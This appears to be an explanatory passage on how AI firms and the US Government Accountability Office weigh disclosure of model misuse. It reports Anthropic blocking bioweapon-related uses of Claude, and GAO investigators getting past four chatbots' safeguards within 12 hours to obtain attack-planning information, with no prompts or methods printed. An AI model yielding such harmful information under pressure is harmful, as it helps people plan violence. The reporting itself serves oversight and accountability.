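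Companies decide for themselves how much to disclose, and their choices vary with the danger. Anthropic publicly described Mythos's abilities but gave the model only to selected partners. In September it reported that it had shut down several attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have contributed to biological weapons. The report showed governments that the threat was real, but also showed other would-be misusers that people were trying.

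The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested four chatbots in the spring of 2026 and withheld more than it had to when it reported the results. Its investigators got past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack. The office dated its report 16 October and released it on 18 November, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The report left out the investigators' prompts and methods and did not identify which platform had supplied which information. The office also agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare the platforms.

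Congress received a finding from a body with no product to sell, and the companies had a chance to respond in writing. The report gave attackers no instructions, but it revealed that investigators had needed less than 12 hours with each platform, so anyone who had given up after an hour now knew it was worth trying for longer.
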